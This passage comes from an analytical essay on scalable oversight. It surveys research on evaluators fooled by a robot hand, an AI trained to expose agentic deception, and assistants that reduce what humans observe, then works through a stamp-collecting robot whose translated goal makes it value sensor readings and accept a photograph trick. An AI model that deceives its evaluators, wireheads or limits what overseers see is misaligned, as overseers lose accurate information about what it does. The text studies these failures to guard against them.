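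Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a way to interpret human feedback using what evaluators believed the AI was doing. They recall an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can treat the evaluators' praise as praise for grasping. Lang and Forré model people as judging a few features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, rather than every detail. They prove that feedback determines what people value if people's beliefs about what they observe vary enough to cover every possible combination of these features. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest using large AI models to estimate these beliefs.

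Developers could also have someone check a fuller record of what an AI did. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second AI to read the complete record of the first one's actions and expose any deception. The penalties for deception are meant to outweigh whatever the first AI gains from the evaluator's errors.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person sometimes has reason to reduce what she sees. If she makes more mistakes when she has complete information, she might choose better with less. The assistant might also withhold information to learn her preferences from how she chooses without it, though this reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly.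 In these cases, the assistant affects what she sees to get an outcome they both want, so a rule that an AI must never reduce what people see would be too simple.

### When an AI applies the argument to itself

An AI could also make the argument's mistake about its own goal. Yampolskiy, citing Peter de Blanc, describes how this could start. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, so the goal may no longer fit the model if the agent learns that the world is made of different things. Yampolskiy adds that a clever agent might change its model on purpose, as an indirect way of wireheading. But an agent could also make the mistake without that motive, by trying to stay faithful to its goal.

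Suppose the stamp robot's first model contains stamps, an album and a sensor. In this model, a reading of fifteen always means fifteen stamps. The robot then learns a much better model, made up of paper, ink and light, which has no variable called "stamps". The robot has to decide what its goal means now. The two models share hardly any objects, but both predict the robot's percepts. So it could value each state of the new model according to what the old model would have inferred from the percepts that state produces:

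$$u_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_e P(e \mid s')\,E_{\text{old}}[\text{stamps} \mid e].$$

This translation makes the robot value its percepts, even though the robot was trying to preserve its goal. It looks faithful because it gives every percept the robot has ever received the value that the old model gave it, and it doesn't require the robot to guess which bits of paper used to be stamps. But suppose someone offers to slide the photograph in front of the sensor while there are five stamps in the album. The sensor will read fifteen, and the old model would have inferred fifteen stamps from that reading, so the robot scores the offer at 15 and accepts.

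Checking the translation against the old goal might not reveal the problem. The old model doesn't include photographs, so it predicts that a robot that maximizes readings will collect exactly as many stamps as one that maximizes stamps. The new model includes photographs, but the robot can't use it to identify what is wrong with them until it has decided what counts as a stamp. Wentworth describes a similar problem for an AI that tries to help a person. If the AI uses the person's model, it may be wrong about the world, but if it uses a better one, the things the person values may not be defined in that model.

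Anything based only on percepts preserves, at best, the average value of the states that look alike, as with the evaluator who couldn't tell two kinds of success apart. Matching percepts therefore fails even when the old model is more realistic. Suppose the robot's sensor has stopped working for good, and the old model again gives the album an 80% chance of holding ten stamps and a 20% chance of being empty. The percepts are the same either way, so the translation has to value both states at the average, 8, though the old goal valued them at 10 and 0. Under the old goal, a thief who emptied the album would remove all its value, but the new robot has no reason to stop him.

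Wentworth notes that people usually measure a model's accuracy by how well it predicts sense data, although the relevant measure here is how well it represents the things someone values. A new model could therefore predict every reading better than the old one and still contain nothing that corresponds to a stamp.

A better translation would look for whatever plays the role in the new model that stamps played in the old one. It would be something that stays in the album when the sensor is off, that the camera and the scale can also detect, and that other people accept in trade. If the old model did not distinguish genuine stamps from good forgeries, both may fit equally well, and the robot's old goal may not settle which it wanted. But both are pieces of paper in an album, and the photograph does not increase the number of either.
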